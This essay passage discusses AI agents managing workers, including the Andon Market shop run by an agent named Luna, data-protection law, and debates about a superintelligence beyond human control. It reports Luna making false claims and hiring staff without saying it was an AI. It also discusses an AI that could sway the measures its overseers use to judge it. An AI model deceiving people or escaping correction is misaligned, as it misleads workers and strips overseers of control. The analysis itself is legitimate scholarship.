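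The Platform Work Directive helps with some of these problems. Platforms must report how many people work through them and, on request, those people's average hours and income, and workers' representatives can inspect the systems. The directive sets no time limit on the use of management software. A law could add one by approving the software for, say, two years, after which the approval would lapse unless the representatives agreed to renew it. They would then have a veto, which the directive's right to consultation does not give them.

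One objection is that companies must behave ethically to survive. Taylor replies that nobody can properly scrutinise the largest ones, and that competition pushes them to grow. Taylor largely accepts another objection, that the approach fails in authoritarian states. A more serious difficulty for workers is that a company can be accountable to the public without being controlled by the people it affects. Passengers far outnumber drivers, so if Uber answered to voters, it might keep fares and pay low because voters like cheap taxis. Taylor's questions also concern companies that affect the public on a large scale, so they would not apply to a warehouse with sixty employees, even though its manager may dominate them just as thoroughly.

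Taylor's proposal also depends on governments, which would have to create watchdogs, open contracts to scrutiny and limit companies they often rely on. EU governments had a much easier task with the Platform Work Directive, since they only had to put a text they had already agreed into national law, but after two years 23 of the 27 had not finished.

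## AI agents as managers

The Platform Work Directive deals with software that tracks people, scores them and acts on the score. Some companies now go further and put an AI agent in charge. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that takes a goal in ordinary words, works out the steps and carries them out using tools such as email or a payment card. If a ratings program blocks a driver at 4.6, someone at the company chose that threshold. An agent told to make a shop profitable might write an attendance policy, apply it or neglect it, and explain it to the staff in a chat message, without anyone at the company choosing any of the wording.

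### The shop in Cow Hollow

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened a shop called Andon Market in the city's Cow Hollow district in April 2026. It gave an agent named Luna a $100,000 budget, a company card and an internet connection, and asked it to run the shop at a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. Employees receive their directions through Slack, a workplace chat service, according to Particle.news' *AI Bot Luna Runs a San Francisco Store in Live Retail Experiment*. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post under Luna's name, describes the agent making "dozens of decisions daily", including staff schedules, mostly without human input. Claw Times, a small news site, reports that Luna hired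 its first two employees without telling them that it was an AI.

Andon Labs legally employs the staff, guarantees their pay and says that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson, however, describes the business as having zero human "decision-makers" (Fortune, 2026).

Luna wrote an employee handbook six days before it hired anyone. Under its rules, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days led to a formal warning, and further ones to dismissal. One employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late when working alone. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a report by The Decoder, Luna formally recorded six of the 17 and let the rest pass. The employee had also bought snacks on the company card and left the shop floor without permission. Andon Labs thinks Luna lost track of its handbook, a common weakness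 of current agents, which follow direct instructions well but struggle to remember things over months or act unprompted.

Accounts differ on how Luna treated the lateness in the meantime. A week before the dismissal was reported, NBC Palm Springs' *AI may be in charge but its performance review says needs improvement* (2026) reported that Luna approved every request for time off and never criticised anyone for coming late. Stan writes that Luna gave progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months. Either way, the employee kept the job until the lab stepped in.

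Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and judge whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance from the lab, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had advised dismissing the employee in a conversation, so a human had to deliver the news.

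Perrigo (2026), in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, presented the case as an early glimpse of life under an AI boss, though humans started the review, steered it and acted on it. Petersson concluded that "a human boss would probably fire them much sooner". An employee who stayed told Pirate Wires, for *The first human fired by AI* (2026), that this was the easiest job he had ever had and that Luna was "a damn near non-entity". He worried more about whether the shop would ever make money. By August it had lost roughly $62,000. Other workers called working under an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting", in Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*.

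One shop with a handful of staff cannot show how agents manage people in general, and its owner gains from the attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market the start-up. On Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* page, the start-up advertises for staff with the promise of organisations "without humans in the loop". But the publicity has put more of a manager's daily conduct on record than the courts ever obtained from Uber.

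### Assistant, arbiter and manager

Research on workplaces where software already influences decisions suggests what might happen to the people around an agent like Luna. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers at their workplaces for about an hour and a half each and had them demonstrate the systems they used. Six were doctors, five worked in banking, and five worked under or with systems for scheduling, hiring or allocating resources. The doctors used software as an assistant that suggested diagnoses, and they made the final decision. In the banks, software was an arbiter that approved or refused loans, and staff had to explain the results to customers. For the last five, it was a manager whose output everyone treated as instructions, either because of formal oversight or because colleagues expected it.

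Lee and colleagues call the bankers' position an accountability-authority asymmetry, because the bankers had to answer for decisions they did not make. A shift supervisor who has to pass on an agent's rota would be in the same position. The asymmetry complicates the power-based account, which tends to divide a workplace into those who hold power and those subject to it. The supervisor has a manager's title and takes much of the blame, but cannot change the rota.

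The study is limited because each role came from a different sector. Doctors may have kept the power to make final decisions because of their profession, regardless of which software the hospital bought. Also, the five people in the third group used scheduling and recommendation programs, not agents that converse and act on their own.

*When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines "manager clone agents", which companies would train on a manager's messages and past decisions to attend meetings, answer staff and approve requests in the manager's style. In six two-hour workshops, 13 managers and 10 workers invented and discussed scenarios involving these clones. Participants liked the idea of a stand-in for meetings and routine tasks, but they feared that nobody would answer for the clone's decisions, that managers would prove replaceable, and that they would no longer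 know whom they were talking to. Hardly any of them had encountered such a clone, so their expectations are not evidence of how clones behave. The last fear does raise a practical problem for data law, because a worker who receives a refusal in her manager's usual phrasing cannot tell whether he ever saw her request, and so does not know whether she has been subject to an automated decision.

### Where the data rules lose their hold

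The GDPR does not generally protect shop staff in California, but Andon Labs also has a business inside the EU. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a Stockholm café that the company handed to an agent named Mona, with a lease, a budget and full authority over operations. Fortune reports that when the café needed a barista, Mona posted the job, screened the CVs, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers. The Platform Work Directive would not apply, because customers use no app to order an individual's labour; they order coffee. Protection would have to come from the GDPR, mainly Article 22.

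Article 22 of the GDPR fits Mona's hiring decisions well, but much less so the months that followed. An applicant whom Mona rejected without any person looking at the file lost the chance of a job, and the regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example of what the article is meant to cover.

Suppose an agent runs a café in Lyon and the forecast for Monday is hot. The agent compares the forecast with last summer's till totals and tells the two baristas on shift to take their breaks before eleven, serve the outside tables first and stay half an hour late. It does not evaluate either of them. The till totals identify nobody, so the only personal data involved are the names on the rota and the accounts that receive the message. A barista who requests her data will receive her rota and messages, which contain nothing to correct. If she also obtained an explanation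 of the logic involved, it would describe the forecast and last summer's till totals.

An instruction to one worker can also rest on data about another. If the Lyon agent sees on the café's security camera that a barista is using her phone, it might ban phones for all the staff. The barista could object to the surveillance. A colleague who was at home that day has to follow the same rule, though nothing in her own file explains it. On the power-based account, both have the same complaint, because neither had any say in the rule.

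Article 22 covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so the size of each instruction matters too. If the Lyon agent sends a barista twelve instructions a shift for 220 shifts a year, she receives 2,640. It tells her to mop now, to swap places with a colleague, or to come in at 7.30 instead of 8. A judge is unlikely to find any one of these significant, though together they make up most of her working life. The workers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed about software in a manager's role wanted ways to inspect and contest its patterns over time, but Article 22 lets a person contest a single decision.

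She might argue that the 2,640 instructions amount to one decision. In the SCHUFA case the CJEU treated the credit score that led to a bank's refusal as itself a decision, and a court could do the same with a fraud flag or a courier's excellence score. But a language-model agent may have no score behind its instructions, because it just reads the latest messages and writes the next one. The instructions may have little in common beyond the owner's original sentence telling the agent to make a profit, which was written by a human.

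Republicans can account for small orders more easily, because they count a power to interfere as domination even when its holder uses it modestly. Their difficulty is that human managers have always given orders like "mop the floor". The main difference is that an agent can write 120 instructions a day for ten staff and check that they follow them, which a human manager could not do. This is a reason to think the same managerial authority weighs more heavily when software exercises it, but how much more would depend on how the owner sets up the agent. Luna, for example, supervised very lightly.

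Companies can also have a person approve everything the agent proposes. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal has refused to accept a purely symbolic review, and its reasoning would apply here. Agents make proper review harder because they produce more to review. If one supervisor covers ten cafés and each café's agent makes 30 proposals a day, she has 300 to review, which leaves 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day without a break.

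The person may also have influenced the proposal before approving it. If the dismissal at Andon Market had happened in Stockholm, the lab could have told a court that its staff asked for the review, gave guidance and made the final decision, and Article 22 would probably not have applied. The employee would then have had a much weaker claim to an explanation of how Luna reached its assessment. But the lab announced publicly that "an AI boss has fired a human employee". Both descriptions are defensible, and a company can use whichever suits its audience.

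Under the GDPR, the controller must answer a complaint, and a controller has to be a person or an organisation. Andon Market's website calls the shop San Francisco's first "AI-owned" boutique and carries a motto signed "Luna, Owner", but Luna is an AI agent and so cannot be the controller. Andon Labs holds the lease, employs the staff and could switch Luna off, so a regulator would have little trouble identifying the controller of a shop like this one.

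Data protection is harder to apply when a small café rents its agent from a supplier that runs it on another company's model. Suppose the agent begins, without anyone asking, to note which baristas sound tired when they call in. The café's owner did not decide to collect these notes and may not know they exist. She is probably still the controller, since the agent works for her purposes, but she can hardly disclose or delete notes she doesn't know about. The delivery company Foodinho had a similar problem when it could not at first explain a score in its own database. If the supplier uses the notes to improve its product, it is likely to be a controller for that use as well. A barista who wants to find out who holds what may have to write to all three companies.

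### What the records make possible

Data law still applies to agents, because they take in far more personal information than a ratings program does. Luna has worked with CVs, interviews, staff messages and camera images. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna monitors employees through the shop's security cameras. An EU café that did the same would need a legal basis, would have to tell staff about the filming and could keep the images only as long as it needed them. The shop's entry in the OECD's incident database, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), lists privacy concerns alongside the agent's false statements, though software wrote the entry and the OECD does not endorse it.

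Luna told a reporter that the shop sold tea, which it did not, and claimed to have signed the lease, which a human had to do. An agent that invents facts about the stock may also invent facts about the staff, and the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. Data protection exists to remedy errors such as a complaint in a barista's file that no customer made. She can have the entry corrected without proving anything about who has power over her.

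Agents also leave a record of how they manage. Because the evidence was in its files, the lab could count the eleven late arrivals that Luna let pass. A human manager usually doesn't write down why he overlooked a colleague's lateness. Anyone may ask for their data under Article 15, whether or not Article 22 applies, so an employee in the EU could request what an agent had written about her and show it to a tribunal. She should read it with some caution, since the reasons an agent writes down may not be what produced the decision.

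Limits on data can also limit what an agent does. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that Google researchers placed in more than 20 teams at a large technology company for five months. The agent joined the teams' group chats, filed bug reports, scheduled meetings and could suggest moving a discussion elsewhere when it distracted the group. Every team member signed a consent form beforehand. An administrator in each team chose which folders the agent could open, members could decide whether it could message them privately, and anyone could keep it from reading a message or document by adding the tag #NoAgent.

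Qadri and colleagues then interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams, choosing some who liked the agent and some who did not. They found that the agent misread teams' unwritten conventions, and that people thought it should earn its independence gradually. With the tag, a team member could not only learn what the agent had read but also stop it from acting on a conversation, which a republican would recognise as a small measure of control.

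The example is limited evidence. The agent could not dismiss anyone or set their pay, and the company could remove the #NoAgent tag. Employees of a technology company are also freer to refuse than a barista is. If a barista marked her messages #NoAgent and missed the instructions that followed, her employer might treat this as a refusal to work.

### Whether software can make a better master

The philosophers Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue in "Rule by Automation" (2022), summarised in Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025), that software could reduce domination for three reasons. An algorithm has no will or intentions, so it cannot be a master. It applies a law or policy without anyone using discretion in individual cases. It is also free of the biases that mood, hunger and pride introduce into human judgement. A packer whose foreman favours his friends might well prefer to be managed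 by a program that counts parcels.

They add the condition that if a bank lets an algorithm decide who gets a loan, its officials must be "under the equal influence of citizens", so that customers can challenge the results and the algorithm does not "simply transmit the will of its creators". They accept that automation could make domination worse without this.

Hamilton thinks AI already threatens republican freedom, because the companies that build algorithms can influence people who cannot hold them to account. His examples come from advertising and social media, but the reasoning applies easily to workplaces. Whoever can rewrite the system keeps the power, even if the system has no desires of its own. Hamilton borrows an image from Pettit, for whom freedom requires open doors and "no doorkeeper who can close a door". On this view, replacing the doorkeeper with an automatic lock helps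 only if the building's owner cannot reprogram the lock at will. Hamilton does not think he and the defenders of automation really disagree, since the condition they set already requires accountability. The remaining dispute is about how often that condition holds.

At Andon Market, the owner seems to hold the power over staff, rather than Luna, the AI manager. Stan and other reports on the shop named Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model behind Luna. When KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* covered the shop in December, the tablet on the counter read "Claude Fable 5.2". The staff had, in effect, acquired a new manager under the old name. An owner who can make such a change without the staff's agreement has power over them, whichever model is running.

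The three reasons also assume that software follows fixed rules, which agents do not reliably do. The employee at Andon Market was on time for only six of 23 shifts, so any nine shifts in a row included at least three late arrivals. If the employee worked nine shifts within 30 days and gave no excuses, a simple program that counted late arrivals would have triggered a formal warning by the ninth. Luna wrote the rule but enforced it only in some cases. Automation should have removed this discretion, which favoured the employee for months but ended when the lab asked a question. By Lovett's standard, the handbook did little to make the manager's power less arbitrary, because it did not reliably constrain anyone.

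An AI agent's judgement can shift for reasons unrelated to the worker, even though an agent does not get hungry as a human manager does. Luna proposed a warning and then, after more guidance, a dismissal for the same attendance record. A worker cannot know what guidance the owner will give, just as she cannot know what mood her foreman will be in.

The claim that software has no will holds up best. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, point out that a machine's outputs can acquire authority through delegation and organisational rules even if the machine does not understand its role. Luna's instructions have authority because Andon Labs told people to follow them, which supports Muldoon and Raekstad's view that the owners hold the power. That view would be harder to apply to an AI that its owners could no longer overrule.

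Because an AI manager has no will, republicans have trouble explaining the harm its mistakes cause. Pettit counts something as interference only if it is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices, so a passenger who unknowingly takes your favourite seat does not interfere with your freedom. In its early weeks Luna failed to schedule a worker for a day. Suppose such a mistake cost a barista a day's wages. Nobody would have intended the loss, and it could happen without any error in her records, so neither domination nor data protection describes it very well. Republicans can blame the owner for exposing her to a manager that makes such mistakes, but a guarantee of pay, like the one Andon Labs gives its staff, would help her more immediately.

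Sparks and Jayaram's argument is most promising where workers help write the rules. A union and an employer could negotiate a handbook that neither could change alone, give the union access to the agent's records, and let an outside arbitrator reverse its decisions. Under these terms, an agent that kept to the handbook could leave workers less exposed to a manager's whims than a foreman would. It would have warned the late employee within weeks, while the employee could still explain the lateness or start arriving on time.

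## A friendly superintelligence with unchecked power

An arbitrator can reverse an AI manager's decision only if someone can make the AI obey. Suppose that a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses humans at almost every intellectual task, assigns the work and sets the wages of a whole country, and that no owner, court or government can overrule it or switch it off. It pays people well, keeps accurate records, collects no more data than it needs and gives everyone an honest reason for each decision. Nobody loses weeks of income or faces a false accusation, so anyone who still objects has to object to the AI's power itself.

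### Sparrow's argument

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, said that people might permanently lose control to computers, and that "if we're lucky" the machines might keep us as pets. Many researchers who take this danger seriously look for ways to make a superintelligence friendly, so that it keeps serving, or at least respecting, human interests. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that even a friendly superintelligence would be a disaster, because "the pets of kind owners are still pets".

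Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, starts from Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as the absence of a master. Luck sets the argument out in steps, which come down to these:

1. People should want to be free.
2. People are not free while something can interfere arbitrarily in their choices, whether or not it ever does.
3. Even a friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in people's choices.
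4. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Few would reject the first step, and the second follows from Pettit's definition. The dispute is mostly about the third. Sparrow considers several ways friendliness might keep the interference from being arbitrary.

Sparrow argues that an AI that interfered only for people's own good would still be a dictator, much as Pettit argues that a kind master is still a master. Sparrow relies on a passage in which Pettit says interference is not arbitrary if the people affected can "more or less effectively contest" it. People cannot do that with an AI they are unable to resist.

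The AI might instead ask people what they want and then do it, as a civil service carries out the decisions of a parliament. Sparrow sees some merit in this but argues that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". Those who hold power must listen to reasons, and citizens must be able to stop them if their reasons are unconvincing. Voters can dismiss a government and, as a last resort, a population can overthrow it. A superintelligence could consult every citizen every day, but it would be no more bound by the results than Elon Musk was by his polls of Twitter users.

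Designers might also build the AI so that it never wanted to harm anyone. Sparrow admits that this case strains republican ideas about freedom, but holds that people would still be at the AI's mercy, since it could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if the AI were unable to act against human interests. Sparrow doubts that humans could impose such a limit on something much cleverer than they are, and wonders whether a machine that could not form certain desires would count as an agent at all. The limit would also make the designers' mistakes permanent. For example, if they thought people need steady work and built the AI to keep everyone employed for forty hours a week, voters could not later reduce the week to thirty.

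Sparrow also applies Pettit's "eyeball test", according to which free people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. People under a superintelligence would have reason to flatter it, as dogs try to please their owners. Sparrow adds that many women and many employees already know what it is like to adapt to the moods of someone powerful. The prediction that people would flatter the AI is less convincing if it has behaved well for fifty years and they have stopped worrying about it. Sparrow answers that they would still know they survived only because the AI let them.

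Sparrow concludes that anyone who thinks AI research may produce a superintelligence should reconsider whether to do it at all. But Sparrow also allows that people might in some circumstances be wise to accept life as an AI's pets, as long as they recognised what they were giving up. The argument therefore leaves open whether a benefit such as a cure for most diseases could ever justify that loss.

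### Luck's reply

Luck tests Sparrow's argument by putting God in place of the AI. The philosopher Richard Swinburne describes this God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. Such a God might act only for our good, but on a judgement we do not control. God might listen to every prayer, but nobody could remove God from power or look God in the eye as an equal. A perfectly good God also cannot want to do evil. Few people think this stops God from being an agent, so Luck sees no reason why a similar limit should stop an AI from being one. Luck concludes that if Sparrow is right, people should hope that God does not exist.

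Anyone who would like there to be a God, whether or not they believe in one, has to reject one of Sparrow's steps. Luck rejects the first, arguing that people should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate them for the right reasons. Luck calls this "optimal" freedom, meaning as much freedom as possible while a well-meaning power can still step in when that is right.

Luck supports this with a story about the far future. Humanity, corrupted by the luxury that a superintelligence has made possible, decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might become a rival. An AI that could not act against human interests would have to allow the attack, while an AI that could act against them would stop it. Luck thinks the second AI is plainly better. Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that children cannot have good, intimate care unless their parents hold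 some power over them that nobody fully controls. Parents should therefore dominate their children as little as possible, but cannot avoid it altogether.

The comparison with God is a problem only for people who want God to exist, and a consistent republican can deny wanting that. Luck tries to persuade these republicans too by imagining aliens who could interfere in our lives but are wise and kind enough to do so only when it is right. It would be odd to wish that such aliens did not exist. But building a superintelligence is different from tolerating powerful aliens who already exist, because its makers would be placing everyone on Earth under a power that hardly anyone had chosen. Sparrow's conclusion is about whether to do the research, so it could be correct even if Luck is right about what to hope for.

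Swinburne also defines God as good, so someone who hopes for that God takes no risk. An AI's goodness would depend on the skill and intentions of its makers. The analogy supports submission to a perfect being much more than submission to a merely friendly AI. Luck largely concedes this and is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate us.

The story about the aliens also supports Luck less than it seems to. In the story, humanity is about to destroy or dominate others, and a republican can want it restrained for the same reason that Sparrow wants an AI restrained. That is a reason to check humanity, but not a reason for whatever checks it to be beyond control. The parenting example has a similar weakness, because children grow up, and until then a court can take them away from parents who abuse their power. Luck accepts that children are vulnerable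 in ways that adults are not, and does not claim that humanity is too immature to govern itself.

Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*, object that Luck's approach is highly problematic if people understand how the superintelligence works, and even more so if they do not. The second case is especially awkward for Luck, who wants the AI to weigh each interference against the freedom it takes away. Stopping a parent who scolds a child too harshly would not justify the loss of freedom, for example, but stopping one who burns a child with a cigarette would. People who could not follow the AI's reasoning could not tell the right kind of dominator from the wrong kind.

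Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines this problem under favourable assumptions. The AI at least tries to do its job, and a constitution limits that job to something like checking that countries keep to a treaty. Human institutions may suspend or dissolve it, and must renew its mandate at intervals. Rost compares it with a central bank, whose experts know more than the legislators who oversee them. The legislators can still see whether the bank has met its inflation target, and they can change its mandate. Overseers of a superintelligence might be unable to judge its performance, because it could influence the measures they used.

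A legal power to switch the AI off is therefore not enough if people lack the practical ability to use it. Republicans normally respond to unchecked power by reforming the institution that holds it, but Rost argues that this remedy "loses its target" when the power comes from the gap in ability between the AI and the people it rules. Pettit's theory assumes that rulers and ruled are roughly equal in understanding. Rost thinks it needs new ideas, not just more careful application, to deal with a ruler that people cannot understand.

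Rost suggests that any workable arrangement would need several AIs that check one another. An example in Blunt's *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination* (2015) gives a reason to doubt that this would be enough. A gunman demands a passer-by's wallet, while an accomplice stands ready to club the gunman if he shoots someone who has paid. The passer-by knows the rule and can rely on the accomplice to enforce it, so on Frank Lovett's definition nobody dominates him. Blunt finds this hard to accept, since the passer-by had no say in the rule and will lose his wallet anyway. Several AIs that held one another to published rules could make people's lives just as predictable without giving them any control over the rules.

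### Domination with nobody behind it

Uber, Deliveroo and Andon Labs were each responsible for their software, so nobody had to decide whether software could dominate people on its own. Pettit and Lovett have both held that only agents can dominate, whether individuals or organised groups. Lovett imagines an island where slavery is legal. One night all the owners come to believe that slavery is wrong, and they sail away for good. Slavery is still legal, but nobody is left to give the slaves orders, so Lovett concludes that nobody dominates them any more.

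Blunt imagines a legislator who imposes a system like apartheid, hands its enforcement to automata that nobody can reprogram, and then dies. The automata apply the laws impartially. The dead legislator is not the master, and neither is the favoured group, which cannot change the laws. The automata are not masters because they have no will, which is also why Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram think that algorithms cannot be masters. Yet the laws restrict the lives of the people they disfavour, who cannot challenge them. Blunt tentatively suggests that this may be "pure" systemic domination, in which a system dominates people although no agent does.

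Lovett's island does not refute this example. Once the owners have gone, nobody enforces the law there, so a former slave can walk to the market, which the automata would prevent. A better objection is that rivers and mountains also limit what people can do, and nobody calls that domination. Blunt can answer that domination involves fixing people's status, meaning their rights and duties, without giving them a say. The automata enforce a ranking of people, which a river does not do. However, Blunt's own definition of domination still includes an agent, who in systemic cases is whoever shaped the system. To cover the automata, the definition would have to allow for dead agents or not require an agent at all.

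Muldoon and Raekstad count Blunt's example as algorithmic domination, but in workplace cases they attribute the power to the bosses who install the software and keep it running.

To see how these answers differ, suppose the owner of a delivery company hands its management to an AI system. The system rewrites its own rules for several years, until neither the owner nor the supplier can work out why it dismisses a courier. The owner can still shut it down. If only agents can dominate, she dominates the couriers, because she could end or replace the system at will. Muldoon and Raekstad would hold her responsible because she installed it and keeps it. On Blunt's approach, she shapes the system, so the couriers are under her power even if she never intervenes in a particular case. A courier finds it harder to defend himself when nobody can trace the reason for his dismissal, but the owner still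 has the power.

Suppose the owner dies and the AI keeps running, earning enough to pay for its own servers. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) describe an AI of this kind in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, and warn that if it harmed someone, there would be no person the law could hold responsible. If only agents can dominate, then whether the couriers are still dominated depends on whether the AI is an agent. If it is, it has become their master. If it is not, it is hard to believe the result, which is that the couriers became free when the owner died, even though their shifts, pay and risk of dismissal did not change.

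Muldoon and Raekstad can still blame the owner for installing the system, and she may have wronged the couriers by doing so. But she is dead and no longer keeps the system running or has any power over them, so this answer explains who is to blame better than it explains the couriers' present situation. Under Blunt's idea of systemic domination, the verdict is the same before and after her death, but the couriers have nobody from whom they could demand a change.

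Leibo and colleagues propose making the AI itself answerable, whether or not it is conscious. Maritime law does this with ships, whose owners may live abroad or hide behind shell companies. A court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay a claim. A court might similarly seize an ownerless agent's money or have its software stopped. This could help the couriers, whose manager has a bank balance and runs on servers that somebody can find. It would not help against a superintelligence that nobody can overrule, because these measures work only if officials can enforce them.

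Sparrow treats a superintelligence as an agent with wishes of its own, so even on Lovett's view it could dominate people without any person controlling it. An AI whose built-in limits stopped it from being an agent would be more like Blunt's automata. Anyone who thinks that only agents dominate would then have to look for the dominator among the people who set the limits. On this view, once those people had died or lost the ability to change the limits, nobody would dominate the population, even if the limits still kept everyone at work for forty hours a week.

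### What data protection can say

The imaginary AI holds accurate records, collects little data and explains its decisions, but it could still breach data-protection law. Article 22 of the GDPR guarantees human intervention when a company automates significant decisions on the basis of contract or consent, and nobody can provide that intervention if nobody can overrule the AI. The AI could therefore lawfully hire and dismiss people only under a law that authorised this and contained other safeguards, and it is hard to see what those could be. On this point the data-protection account gives a reason to object to unchecked power even when every decision is correct, much as Pettit's would.

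The data protection objection covers only significant decisions about identifiable people. If the AI used anonymous statistics to set the length of the working week for the whole country, nobody could invoke Article 22 of the GDPR, although the decision would affect everyone. If the AI's owner no longer exists, there is also no controller for a regulator to fine.

The right to an explanation would also lose much of its value. Rost distinguishes hidden reasoning, which better tools could reveal, from reasoning that people could not follow even with full access to it. The AI could provide the understandable explanation that the CJEU requires, but nobody could check whether it matched the AI's actual reasoning.

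A superintelligence that truthfully explained its decisions would still be in charge. In *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, Maas (2024) imagines a dictator who tells his subjects when, how and why he will interfere with them. They understand him better, but nothing forces him to serve their interests. Maas thinks accountability probably requires explanation but also needs laws with "participation teeth", which would let citizens force those who develop and use AI to act on what citizens say. Such laws could restrain the companies building a superintelligence, but they would come too late once nobody could overrule it.

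### Whether the charge is too broad

If God, parents and kind aliens all dominate people, then so does any stranger strong enough to rob them, and domination may seem too broad a charge. The philosophers Henry Richardson and James Bohman avoid this by counting only power that recognised institutions support. On their view a slave owner dominates his slave, because the institution of slavery obliges her to obey, but a gunman does not dominate his victim. Blunt objects that this leaves out people whom traffickers hold in debt bondage, who live much like slaves although no law recognises their owners. Their view would also imply that a superintelligence that had taken power without legal authority did not dominate people.

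Blunt answers that the risk of robbery is a mild form of domination, because most people can protect themselves to some extent and still plan their lives, whereas a slave's plans always depend on her master's permission. Republicans aim to reduce domination as far as possible but do not expect to abolish it.

This answer works for robbers, but it makes the friendly superintelligence look worse. The AI can interfere in more choices than any slave owner could, and nobody can leave its reach. Suppose one packer has a foreman who shouts at her and docks her pay unfairly, though a tribunal can overrule him. Another packer works for the friendly AI and earns twice as much as the first. Judged by domination alone, the packer under the AI is worse off, but many people would choose her job. A republican can reply that a hungry labourer might also choose a generous slave owner over a bad employer,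 and that this would not show that slavery is harmless.

Lovett claims more modestly that domination is only one of the concepts we should use to judge institutions. On this view, the AI's power counts against it, but its generosity may still outweigh that. Sparrow's case for stopping the research then needs a further premise, that no likely benefit is worth the loss of freedom, and this premise does not follow from the definition of domination.

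Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer would say that a reliably friendly AI reduces people's freedom very little, because it is unlikely to interfere. But people would have to rely on it for a long time, and if the chance that it turned against them were one in a thousand each year, the chance over a century would be nearly one in ten. Defenders of freedom as non-interference therefore also have reason to worry about a power that nobody can take back. If Rost is right about oversight, the overseers would have no independent way to estimate the yearly risk.
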